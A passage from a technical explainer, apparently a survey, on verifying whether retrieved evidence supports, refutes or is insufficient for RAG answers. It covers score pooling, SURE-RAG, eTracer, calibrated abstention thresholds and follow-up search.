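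A pair score can also mean two things. Kumar's model was trained to judge whether a passage establishes the statement on its own, so it gives a low score to each part of a multi-hop proof. Pooling scores like these tends to reject multi-hop claims even when the evidence is complete. Qiu and colleagues trained the pair verifier in their system, SURE-RAG, to give a high support score to any passage that forms part of the proof, and pooling scores of this kind tends to accept multi-hop claims when the evidence is incomplete.

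### How the highest score and the average go wrong

Suppose the passage about Alder's location is missing, and a pair verifier of the SURE-RAG kind gives these support scores (all invented):

| Passage | Support score |
|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme | 0.72 |
| Mira was born in Alder | 0.12 |

Taking the highest score gives 0.72, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the claim. That score is reasonable for a passage that is a necessary part of the proof, but the system wrongly treats it as a score for the whole proof.

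Averaging fails in a different case, when only one passage is relevant. Suppose one passage states that Acme's founder was born in Belgium, and the other four are about umbrellas. The refutation scores are 0.92, 0.03, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, which average 0.21. The four irrelevant passages are almost entirely neutral, so the average favours Insufficient even though the first passage is enough to refute the answer. Retrieving more irrelevant passages makes this worse. Five more at 0.03 each would lower the average to 0.12.

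A builder could take the highest refutation score among the passages and use a stricter rule for support. This catches the Belgian passage, but it also lets one mistakenly high score decide the verdict. If the verifier wrongly flags 2% of irrelevant passages as refuting the claim, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten irrelevant passages is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

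Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried to avoid dilution by leaving the neutral scores out. They weighted each sentence's support and contradiction scores by its relevance *R*, then calculated the share of the total that was support:

P(support) = Σ *R*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *R*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the support and contradiction scores for sentence *i*. On the 166 claims used to choose a rule, this rule scored a Macro-F1 of 0.724 over the two labels present, compared with 0.645 for taking the highest scores and 0.571 for taking the most relevant sentence alone. It would also handle the Belgian passage correctly. But when the sentences are almost entirely neutral, the small remaining probability of support or contradiction decides the verdict. This explains much of that verifier's failure, described in the previous section, to recognise insufficient evidence. For 61.5% of the 978 insufficient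 claims the verifier got wrong, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral.

Adding up scores has another problem, which Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, calls count-scale drift. A rule that counts endorsements gives a conclusion a score of two whether two of three sources endorse it or two of six do. Suppose a reader endorses a true conclusion 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the conclusion has a 20% chance of being true before anyone reads anything. If two of three independent sources endorse it, the probability rises to 39%. If two of six do, it falls to about 0.1%, because the other four didn't endorse it.

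Wu's correction adds a negative amount for each source that doesn't mention the claim, but Wu warns that it may not apply to retrieval. A passage about Acme's umbrellas is unlikely to mention where the founder was born, so the omission means little. Wu's discount for sources with a common origin is more useful for RAG. It multiplies the evidence from *m* such sources by 1/(1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)), where *ρ* measures how closely they agree for reasons other than the truth of the claim. Five exact copies of a press release, with *ρ* close to 1, then count as about one source. Wu derived the correction for omissions mathematically but offers the discount only as a rule of thumb, and tested neither in the experiments.

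### Filtering passages one at a time

Some systems use pair scores to discard passages that don't seem to support an answer before they write one. Kumar tested such a filter on five retrieved passages per question, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to write the answers. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Dataset | All five passages | Filtered passages | Only the necessary passages |
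|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.0 | 33.6 | 55.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.0 | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| MuSiQue, two-hop questions | 20.9 | 9.7 | 40.9 |

Filtering was worse than leaving the distractors in. It kept an average of 1.2 passages and only 35–46% of the necessary ones. One HotpotQA question is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer is in the paragraph about Shirley Temple, whose name isn't in the question, so nothing in it looks like an answer until the reader knows she was in the film.

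*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports a related weakness in trained entailment models, which ranked evidence spread over several sentences worse than a simple similarity search did, apparently because they scored partly supporting sentences too close to neutral ones.

The same approach works when one passage is enough. On SQuAD, where a single paragraph contains the answer, Kumar's entailment model ranked the right paragraph above a distractor 93% of the time without being given the answer. On the three multi-hop datasets, it did so only 52–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

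#### Asking about one link at a time

Pair scoring is much more useful if the verifier checks each link in the chain separately. For the Acme claim, the questions would be who founded Acme, then where Mira was born, then which country Alder is in. Because the last question includes the name "Alder", which came from another passage, a pair verifier can tell the Alder passage from the Dunmere one.

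Kumar tested this on MuSiQue, which breaks every question into smaller ones. When the entailment model had to find the passage for a later link, its AUROC was 0.546 with the original question and 0.840 with the right sub-question. Sub-questions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the AUROC to only 0.637, even when Qwen could read the top retrieved paragraph. Most of that gain was on two-hop questions. Qwen wrote only one follow-up question each time, which isn't enough for a chain of three or four links. The repair is promising but not yet proven, because Kumar didn't test whether better sub-questions led to better final answers.

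### SURE-RAG: learning how to combine the scores

SURE-RAG keeps the pair verifier but replaces the fixed pooling rule with a small trained classifier. It works in four steps:

1. A DeBERTa cross-encoder reads the question, the claim and one passage, and gives probabilities for support, refutation and neutral. It repeats this for every passage.
2. The system summarises all these probabilities in a short list of numbers, called features.
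3. A logistic regression turns the features into probabilities for Supported, Refuted and Insufficient.
4. The system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the probability of Supported, and uses the result to decide whether to answer.

The features fall into four groups:

| Group | Features | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim coverage | The most likely relation for each claim | Find central claims without support |
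| Relation strength | Highest support, highest refutation, average neutral | Record the strongest passages and how much is off topic |
| Uncertainty | Entropy, disagreement between passages, conflict between support and refutation | Detect unclear or conflicting evidence |
| Retrieval | Uncertainty of the retriever | Detect a weak search |

Entropy is a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. It is highest when all three are equally likely.

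For each label, the logistic regression computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results to a constant. It then turns the three scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as the last layer of a neural verifier does. The regression has only a handful of inputs, so a builder can read the weights and see, for example, how much a high refutation score counts against Supported. This makes it easier to inspect than a model that reads all the text at once.

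The score for deciding whether to answer is

score = p(Supported) − *βu*

where *u* combines the entropy, disagreement, conflict, lack of claim coverage and, optionally, the retriever's uncertainty. With p(Supported) = 0.85, *u* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.2, the score is 0.75. The system answers if the most likely label is Supported and the score reaches a threshold. Qiu and colleagues chose *β* and the threshold on development data.

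#### The benchmark

Testing this requires claims with complete, incomplete and contradictory evidence. Qiu and colleagues made 4,026 examples from 900 HotpotQA questions and kept all versions of a question in the same split.

| Evidence condition | How they made it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the necessary facts, plus distractors | Supported |
| Partial | At least one necessary fact removed | Insufficient |
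| Hard insufficient | Related text that lacks the necessary relation or step | Insufficient |
| Irrelevant | Distractors only | Insufficient |
| Natural refutation | Original evidence, but with a name, number, date or yes/no answer changed in the claim | Refuted |

The benchmark does not allow altered answers of the form "not X", because the word "not" would give away the label, as it does in FEVER. It contains 20,130 claim-passage pairs, an average of exactly five passages per example.

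These are the results, averaged over three training runs for the neural models:

| Method | Macro-F1 | F1, Supported | F1, Refuted | F1, Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| Highest pair score | 0.595 | 0.320 | 0.793 | 0.672 |
| Average pair score | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| SURE-RAG, pooled scores only | 0.838 | 0.779 | 0.939 | 0.797 |
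| One DeBERTa reading all passages | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.873 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 | 0.847 | 0.951 | 0.888 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.908 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 0.899 |

GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same test examples, scored 0.728. It had no training on the benchmark and is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of how a current judge would do.

Taking the highest score did especially badly on Supported and fairly well on Refuted. This fits the worked examples, since one passage can often refute a claim here, but supporting one usually takes at least two.

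### How much of SURE-RAG's result holds up

SURE-RAG clearly beats fixed pooling, but the fixed rules were bound to do poorly because the pair verifier was trained to label each necessary fact as "support" and the rules had no information about how many such facts a claim needs. A variant that trains a classifier on only a few pooled scores accounts for 0.187 of SURE-RAG's 0.243 gain over averaging, so most of the improvement comes from learning how to weigh the scores.

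The classifier may simply have learned a cut-off on the average neutral score. If two of five passages support the claim and the rest are neutral, that average is around 0.6. Replacing one supporting passage with a distractor raises it to around 0.8. A cut-off between these values would find many of the gaps in this benchmark, because HotpotQA questions are built around two paragraphs. It would be wrong for claims that need only one passage, or that need four.

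#### The retrieval feature

SURE-RAG's lead over the joint model, which reads everything, is only 0.006, within the variation between training runs. The calibrated version of SURE-RAG leads by more, but Qiu and colleagues didn't report a calibrated version of the joint model.

Even this tie depends on the retrieval feature. Its scores came from how the researchers constructed the examples, so they may reveal which facts the researchers meant to include. Macro-F1 falls from 0.895 to 0.837 without the feature, and to 0.835 when the scores come from BM25, a standard word-matching search method that a real system could use. Both figures are about the same as the 0.838 for pooled scores alone, and about five points below the joint model.

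Qiu and colleagues point out that 0.837 is still far above averaging, so the construction scores don't drive the whole result. But SURE-RAG matches joint reading only with those scores. The features that should distinguish it from ordinary pooling made little difference. Removing claim coverage or conflict left the score almost unchanged, and removing disagreement raised it to 0.906. Claim coverage had little chance to help because each answer contained a single claim.

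#### Shortcuts and doubtful labels

Counting the words shared by the evidence and the claim scored 0.610, better than taking the highest pair score and not far below averaging the pair scores. So some of the benchmark can be solved without understanding the evidence. This problem was much worse in an earlier version built from SciFact, where word overlap alone scored 1.4 times as high as the system being tested, and even text length beat the system. Qiu and colleagues kept that version only as a warning and built the HotpotQA one.

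Another test compared SURE-RAG's probability of Supported for the same claim with full and damaged evidence. The probability was higher with full evidence in every comparison with partial, hard insufficient or irrelevant evidence, but the average drop was only 0.42 for partial evidence, compared with 0.77 for hard insufficient and 0.80 for irrelevant evidence. The test counted any drop as a success, even if the system would still have accepted the claim.

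Some of the "partial" examples may be sufficient. According to the dataset's original paper, *HotpotQA* (2018), most questions need a fact from each of two paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* by hiding one of the two paragraphs from human readers. The readers' F1 on 200 questions that link two paragraphs fell only from 87 to 82. The researchers also examined 100 such questions and judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs.

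Some of the other 73 questions would still have the right label in SURE-RAG's benchmark. For 35 of them, readers could guess the answer by elimination. The Corliss Archer question is one of these, because only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government position. Without the paragraph about the film, nothing shows that she is the right actress, so Insufficient is still correct. The more worrying cases are the 34 in which one paragraph contained everything needed to answer. One question asks for the founder of Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company has only one founder, so the paragraph naming him is enough.

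The share of wrong labels is probably lower than 34%, because Min and colleagues always kept the paragraph with the answer, while a partial example may omit it. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o check 300 of their refuted examples, and it accepted 260. They report no such check for the partial examples.

### What the risk figures can show

Qiu and colleagues also ranked the test cases by SURE-RAG's score and measured the risk of answering only the top 30%, 50% or 70%. At 30%, the risk was 0.164, compared with 0.259 for averaging. At 70%, SURE-RAG did slightly worse than averaging. They say its advantage narrows as the system answers more questions, but most of that narrowing is unavoidable.

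Let *s* be the share of cases that are truly supported and *k* the share that the system answers. Even a perfect ranking can't find more supported cases than exist, so the lowest possible risk is

max(0, 1 − *s*/*k*)

This is a form of the ideal curve in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), where risk stays at zero until the system has answered every case it can get right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses the distance from such a curve to measure the room for improvement.

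Qiu and colleagues don't give *s*, but their results reveal it roughly. Taking the highest pair score gave a risk of 0.534 at 70%, so at least 0.7 × (1 − 0.534), or 32.6%, of the cases must be supported. The true share is probably not much higher, since a verifier as accurate as SURE-RAG should place nearly all the supported cases in the top 70%. If it is one third, the figures look like this:

| | 30% answered | 50% answered | 70% answered |
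|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible risk | 0 | 0.333 | 0.524 |
| Highest pair score | 0.318 | 0.405 | 0.534 |
| Average pair score | 0.259 | 0.378 | 0.535 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.164 | 0.360 | 0.546 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.167 | 0.351 | 0.549 |

At 70%, every method is within three points of the minimum, so the comparison shows almost nothing about their quality. The figure also describes an impractical system, because it has to answer many cases it has labelled Refuted or Insufficient. At 50%, SURE-RAG is close to the best possible result, and the differences between methods are still compressed.

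Only the 30% figure does much to distinguish good rankings from bad ones. SURE-RAG is well ahead there, but about one in six of its answers lacked support, while a perfect ranking would have made no errors. Calibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match how often the system is right, didn't reduce this error rate. It can make probabilities more accurate without improving the order of the cases.

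### The reversal on HaluBench

Qiu and colleagues then tried SURE-RAG on HaluBench, a set of answers labelled only as safe or unsafe, without retraining it or adjusting its thresholds. Its F1 for unsafe answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o, although SURE-RAG had scored higher than GPT-4o on the HotpotQA benchmark. GPT-4o was right where SURE-RAG was wrong in 291 cases, and the opposite was true in 113.

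They conclude that checking sufficiency under controlled conditions and detecting natural hallucinations are different problems. This is partly right, since the answers in HaluBench are longer and its labels follow different rules. But the best fixed pooling rule scored 0.486 with the same kind of pair verifier, which suggests that much of the trouble was in the trained combination step, whose weights suited the evidence sets in the HotpotQA benchmark and transferred poorly to others. A builder who adopts this design should expect to retrain the classifier on evidence from their own retriever, using the number of passages it normally returns.

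### eTracer: reading the sentences together

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the whole answer and all the retrieved text in one input. eTracer compares every sentence of the answer with every sentence of the evidence and labels whether the evidence sentence supports the answer sentence, contradicts it or is irrelevant. An answer with 3 sentences and evidence with 20 therefore produces a table of 60 labels.

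The input has a marker after each sentence. ModernBERT, a language model with 395 million parameters, computes a vector for each marker, and each vector can draw on all the other sentences. A small network then takes the vectors for one answer sentence and one evidence sentence and chooses a label. All 60 labels require only one run of ModernBERT, whereas a pair verifier would need 60 runs.

Chu and colleagues trained and tested it on 700 human-written answers about medicine, finance, technology and other subjects. Annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs of sentences but only 94 contradicting ones, so the team wrote extra paragraphs that contradicted the answers, which added 3,246 more pairs. Some contradictions were direct, such as changing "increases" to "decreases", while others required inference. For example, a trial in which patients taking a drug lived no longer than those on a placebo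 contradicts the claim that the drug reduces deaths.

To isolate the effect of joint reading, a pair verifier was trained with the same starting model, data and loss. The table gives F1 for each relation on the test set.

| Method | Support | Contradiction | Average | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair verifier | 72.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | About 73 |
| eTracer | 75.6 | 89.2 | 82.4 | 1 |
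| GPT-4o, seven worked examples | 78.1 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B, seven worked examples | 78.1 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 1 |

Reading the evidence sentences jointly improved results by an average of 17.7 points for contradiction but only 2.9 for support, over three training runs. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from comparing a supporting sentence with a contradicting one that uses nearly the same words. When they blocked the evidence sentences from influencing one another, F1 fell to 57.5 for support and 75.6 for contradiction. This shows that eTracer relies on the connections between sentences, though a model trained with them would probably do worse without them in any case.

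Shuffling the evidence sentences also lowered eTracer's F1 for contradiction to 70.4, almost exactly the pair verifier's score. Chu and colleagues take this as proof that the gain comes from the structure of the text. But they had put each invented contradiction in a short document of its own, so eTracer may partly have learned to spot documents of that kind, which shuffling breaks up. Different people wrote the contradictions for training and testing, which should remove clues from an individual writer's style but not the clue from the separate short documents.

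The natural contradictions are therefore the more important test. eTracer found 18 of the 24 in the test set, and the matched pair verifier found one. An off-the-shelf entailment model not trained on the benchmark found about ten, so training on invented contradictions seems to have made the pair verifier worse at finding real ones. Twenty-four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap of 18 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

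#### From a map of evidence to a verdict

eTracer doesn't itself decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Its labels show which sentences bear on a statement and in which direction, but a sentence can count as support while supplying only part of a proof. A rule that accepts every statement with at least one supporting sentence would repeat the mistake of taking the highest score.

The benchmark can't measure this problem. After the team added its contradictions, 98.9% of the answer sentences had both supporting and contradicting evidence, and none had neither. Under the rules used here, nearly all of those sentences would be Insufficient because of conflict, and none because of missing evidence. The results are good evidence that joint reading helps to find contradictions, but they don't show that it helps to find missing evidence.

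The map is still useful to people. In a study by Chu and colleagues, 30 participants were shown statements that the sources contradicted. They declined to use them 27.9% of the time with only the documents, 23.4% with supporting sentences highlighted, and 51.9% with contradicting sentences highlighted too. Human annotators chose the highlights, so eTracer's own mistakes would lower the 51.9% figure. Highlighting only the supporting sentences did not help readers notice a conflict, and it may have made the statements look better supported than they were.

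### When to pool and when to read jointly

Pooling is sensible when one passage usually settles each claim, as with opening hours, prices or a rule in a manual. Keeping the highest support and highest refutation scores separate leaves conflicts visible and shows which passage led to the verdict. If the system searches again and finds one new passage, the pair verifier reads only that one, while a joint verifier has to reread the whole set.

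Joint reading is the better default for multi-hop claims, ambiguous names and passages that disagree. Both benchmarks support this. The plain joint model beat SURE-RAG once the doubtful retrieval scores were removed, and eTracer beat its matched pair verifier. Wu favours separate reading but recommends putting everything in one prompt when the sources are few, similar in quality and not in conflict.

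Costs depend on the number of passages and their length. For one claim with three links, the approaches need this many runs of the verifier:

| Approach | 5 passages | 20 passages | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each passage | 5 | 20 | A rule or classifier to combine the scores |
| Score every pair of passages | 10 | 190 | Can't cover a three-passage proof |
| Score each passage for each of three sub-questions | 15 | 60 | A model to write the sub-questions |
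| Read all passages together | 1 | 1 | A much longer input |

Reading all the passages in a single run doesn't always take less computation than reading them separately. A standard cross-encoder compares every word with every other word, and this work grows with the square of the length. For five passages of equal length, the comparisons take five times as much work when the model reads the passages together. The rest of the work grows only in proportion to the length, and joint reading avoids repeating the claim with every passage.

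The text may also be too long for the model. Chu and colleagues tested a version of eTracer that divided long evidence between several runs. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the test answers needed more than one run, and the overall average F1 fell only from 82.4 to 81.6. But the model can't compare or combine sentences from different runs, so a multi-hop proof could be split between them.

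Another weakness of joint reading is that the order of the passages can change the verdict. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models were generally more accurate when the evidence was near the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle. Llama models were more sensitive to this than Qwen3 models. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the order of correct and conflicting evidence and found that the effect varied between models and was generally smaller for those that reason before answering. A builder can measure the problem by shuffling the passages and counting how many verdicts change. Pooling by the highest or average score doesn't have this weakness.

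Running both kinds of verifier and accepting a verdict only when they agree did poorly in the one direct test here. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues combined their pooled DeBERTa verdicts with those of Qwen3 8B, which read the same five sentences together, and treated every disagreement as Insufficient. This corrected 11 of Qwen3's mistakes but overturned 133 of its correct verdicts, so Macro-F1 fell from 0.794 to 0.739. The pooled verifier was very weak, and a better one would do less damage. Still, the builder should check that the second verifier corrects more verdicts than it spoils before letting it override the first.

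## Choosing what to do with each verdict

Qiu and colleagues' system answers only if the verifier's verdict is Supported, and otherwise abstains. A more helpful system would correct the answer if the verdict is Refuted and look for more evidence if it is Insufficient.

| Verdict | First action | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Give the answer and cite the passages that establish it | If the verifier isn't confident enough, treat the verdict as Insufficient |
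| Refuted | Correct the answer from the evidence and check the new version | Show the user the passage that conflicts with the answer |
| Insufficient | Search for the missing fact | Abstain and say what is missing |

For the Acme claim, a useful citation includes all three passages, because a reader who sees only "Alder is a city in France" can't check where the founder was born. If the evidence puts Alder in Belgium, the system can replace "France" with "Belgium". The corrected sentence is a new claim, so the verifier has to check it too. Even with that check, the system can replace a true answer with a false one after a mistaken Refuted verdict, as happened with some of the cardiology answers.

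When the verdict is Insufficient because the sources conflict, as with the two founding dates for Acme, the system should give both versions and their sources. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) presents a system that can do this. It calculates one uncertainty score from all the passages, then answers directly if the score is below 0.35, abstains if it is 0.65 or more, and otherwise explains that the sources disagree. On questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, it acknowledged the disagreement in 51.2% of conflict cases, compared with 35.2% for the best of three other systems. Responses with an unsupported or contradicted statement fell from 45.3% to 34.8%, partly because it abstained more often.

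This design uses a single score that mixes conflict with missing evidence. Under the system's formula, two passages that strongly support different dates can score 0.42, while one passage that weakly supports one date can score 0.50. The system would report a disagreement in both cases, although the second has only one passage. Separate scores for conflict and missing evidence avoid this problem.

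### How sure the system should be before it answers

The right probability threshold for acting on a Supported verdict depends on how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer. For a question about a drug dose, a probability of 0.55 is too low to justify answering.

Suppose a wrong answer costs *w*, abstaining costs *a*, and a right answer costs nothing. "Wrong" here means that the evidence doesn't support the answer. If the probability of Supported is *p*, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*. The system should answer when this is no more than the cost of abstaining:

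(1 − *p*)*w* ≤ *a*, which gives *p* ≥ 1 − *a*/*w*

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as abstaining, *w* = 10 and *a* = 1, so the threshold is 0.9. At *p* = 0.95, the average penalty for answering is 0.5, so answering is better than abstaining. At *p* = 0.8 it is 2, so the system should abstain. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, which helps because builders can rarely put a number on either one.

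This is a version of a rule that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. Scoring schemes used to train models imply thresholds in the same way. *TIAR* (2026) analyses one that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A wrong answer scores two points less than a correct one and abstaining scores one point less, so the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, which is too low for most medical or legal uses.

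For an answer with several claims, *p* must be the probability that the evidence supports all of them. If an answer has five claims and the verifier's errors are independent, each claim needs a probability of about 0.98 for the whole answer to reach 0.9.

The builder should apply the threshold in code, because models don't reliably follow one stated in a prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though the stated threshold was 10%.

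### Making the probabilities mean what they say

The rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose a verifier gives 0.95 to each claim in a group, but the evidence supports only 80% of them. The system answers because the expected loss is calculated as 0.5, but the actual average loss is 2, twice the loss from abstaining.

A verifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives claims a 0.9 probability of Supported, the evidence should support 90% of them. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the builder sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose one bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 are right, for an accuracy of 0.85. Another has 40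 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 24 are right, for an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

ECE normally measures the calibration of confidence in whichever label the model chose. The answering rule uses the probability of Supported, so a builder should check that probability's calibration separately, especially near the threshold, where it matters most. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested Jev, a commercial two-label verifier, on 495 claims. Its worst error was at the bottom of the scale, where it gave an average probability of 0.05 to claims that were supported 29% of the time. A system with a threshold of 0.9 should withhold those claims whether their probability is 0.05 or 0.29. Jev's smaller overconfidence between 0.92 and 0.98 could do more harm, because the system would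 answer there.

#### Correcting the scale

Temperature scaling is a common remedy. It divides the verifier's raw scores by a number *T* before the softmax:

p(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The scores of 2, 1 and −1 in the earlier training example gave probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. With *T* = 2 they become 0.547, 0.332 and 0.122. The builder chooses *T* using labelled examples the verifier wasn't trained on. *SupportCal* (2026) points out that changing *T* never changes which label has the highest probability, so it can't correct a wrong label, but it can stop the system from acting on a label with low probability.

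*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on decisions. Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions from memory, without retrieval, and a filter released an answer only if the answer's estimated probability of being correct was above a threshold *t*. A correct answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and abstaining 0. By the rule above, this scoring makes *t* the best threshold. The table averages the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The last column is for NQ-Open, a second set of questions that the researchers didn't use for calibration.

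| Method | Questions answered, TriviaQA | Answers wrong, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Filter by raw confidence | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Filter by calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Filter by a trained scorer, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 | −0.012 |
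| Never answer | 0% | | 0 | 0 |

Before calibration, the filter was worse than never answering. Calibrating it on 500 questions made it slightly useful without changing the order of its scores. Training a separate model to score the answers helped more because it also improved the order. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than never answering. Calibration on one kind of question may therefore fail on another, so a builder needs labelled examples from the system's own users.

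With enough such examples, the builder can skip calibration, try different cut-offs on them and keep the one with the lowest loss. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared one cut-off on recalibrated scores with separate cut-offs for different groups of uncalibrated scores, and both reduced the loss by up to 0.028 per item, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. Calibration is more convenient if the losses vary, because the builder can calculate a new cut-off for each kind of question instead of searching again.

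A higher confidence threshold leaves more claims unsettled. In a test by Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that sells RAG systems, accepting only Jev's most confident verdicts raised the share of its "supported" verdicts that were right from 84.1% to 97.1%, but Jev settled only 35.2% of the claims. They couldn't try this with GPT-6 Astra because its provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. A builder using such a model could ask it to judge each claim several times and calibrate the share of Supported verdicts, but this would cost more.

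### Searching for the missing fact

Below the threshold, searching again is often better than abstaining at once, and the same penalties determine when it is worthwhile. Suppose the penalty is 1 for abstaining, 10 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a search. If the search finds the missing passage, *p* rises to 0.97 and the expected penalty for answering is 0.3, which is 0.7 less than the penalty for abstaining. The search is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

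A new search is more likely to succeed if the query names what is missing. The judge in *S2G-RAG* fills in a short form with the missing attribute and the entity it belongs to. For the Acme claim without its last passage, these would be "country" and "Alder". The system adds them to the original question to make the next query. On HotpotQA, the system answered 43.3% of questions exactly right, compared with 41.5% when the judge described the gap in a free-form sentence and 27.5% without the judge.

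The judge called evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases where a necessary document was missing, and insufficient in 31.60% of cases where every necessary document was present. This caution is preferable because an unnecessary search takes time, but stopping early can produce an unsupported answer. The gains levelled off after a few rounds of searching, and repeated search has brought no gain in some other tests, so the system needs a limit on the number of rounds.

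#### BeliefRAG's separate scores

Pu (2026), in *BeliefRAG*, designed a controller that distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. After each search, a language model reads the passages and gives four scores between 0 and 1: how well they support a complete answer, how strongly they conflict, how much of the required information is missing, and how uncertain the answer remains. The controller combines these with the passages' relevance, how much the last search added and how many tokens it has spent. It blends most of its new estimates with the previous ones, so that one odd reading doesn't change its course. Then it goes through these conditions in order:

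| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Conflict is at least 0.50, or reliability is below 0.30 | Remove the bad passages, rewrite the query and search again |
| The chance that the generator will answer correctly is at least 0.50 | Answer |
| Another search has at least a 10% chance of making the question answerable | Search again, rewriting the query first if the last search found little new |
| None of these | Give the best available answer, or abstain |

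Pu tested this on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with up to three searches per question. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | F1, BeliefRAG | F1, fixed repeated search | Tokens, BeliefRAG | Tokens, fixed repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.572 | 0.555 | 3,890 | 6,350 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.552 | 0.523 | 3,777 | 5,812 |

The 35–39% saving in tokens is clearer than the gain in F1, which is small for a sample of 600 questions. With gpt-oss-120b, fixed repeated search still did better on two of the six datasets. Most of the benefit came from replacing weak passages. On multi-hop questions, accuracy was 68% for the full system and 63% when it removed weak passages without searching for replacements.

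When Pu planted passages supporting a false answer, BeliefRAG gave that answer for 25% of questions, compared with 35–41% for the other systems. It gave the true answer for only 30%. The conflict score is useful here, but it can't show which answer is true.

Pu trained BeliefRAG's rule for answering to predict whether the generator would answer correctly, not whether the evidence is sufficient. The generator is also prompted to give its best short answer even if the documents don't contain one. In one example, the system had to name the English group that a drummer signed to the label Private Music had belonged to. Its first search found a passage naming Ringo Starr. It then dropped four unhelpful passages and searched for Starr's group, but this search returned only distractors. The estimated chance of a correct answer was now 0.53, so the system answered "The Beatles", which is right but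 appears nowhere in its evidence.

A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this. With the weights Pu published for gpt-oss-120b, the estimate can only range from about 0.41, when the evidence is useless, to 0.79, when it is perfect, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 would never answer. It would make more sense to use BeliefRAG's scores to direct the search and have a separate verifier decide whether the final answer is Supported.

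#### Recognising that the fact isn't there

If the documents don't contain the missing fact, the system should eventually abstain. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested whether agents do this by removing the passages needed to answer 400 questions from each of three datasets. An agent using an ordinary hybrid search refused to answer 76.7% of the time and gave an unsupported wrong answer 12.8% of the time. With a search that let the agent require particular words, the figures were 82.8% and 8.3%. Unlike a semantic search, a search for required words can return nothing, and several empty results are a clear sign that the fact is missing.

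The refusal should include what the system found. For example, the reply "The documents say that Mira was born in Alder, but not which country Alder is in" gives the user something to look up.

### Showing passages on both sides

When a claim goes to a person, the system has to decide which passages to show. Showing everything wastes the reader's time, but a short list may leave out the decisive passage. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) presents a way to control how often that happens. The method, Conformal Evidence Sets (CES), returns one set of passages that may support the claim and another that may refute it. If the retrieved passages include real supporting evidence, the first set will contain at least one such passage with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The second set has the same guarantee for refuting evidence.

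CES starts with an ordinary pair verifier, which gives each passage a probability of supporting the claim. Subtracting this from 1 gives a score that is low when the passage looks like good support. To set the threshold, the builder needs *n* calibration claims for which people have marked the supporting passages, and then follows these steps:

1. For each calibration claim, record the lowest score among its truly supporting passages.
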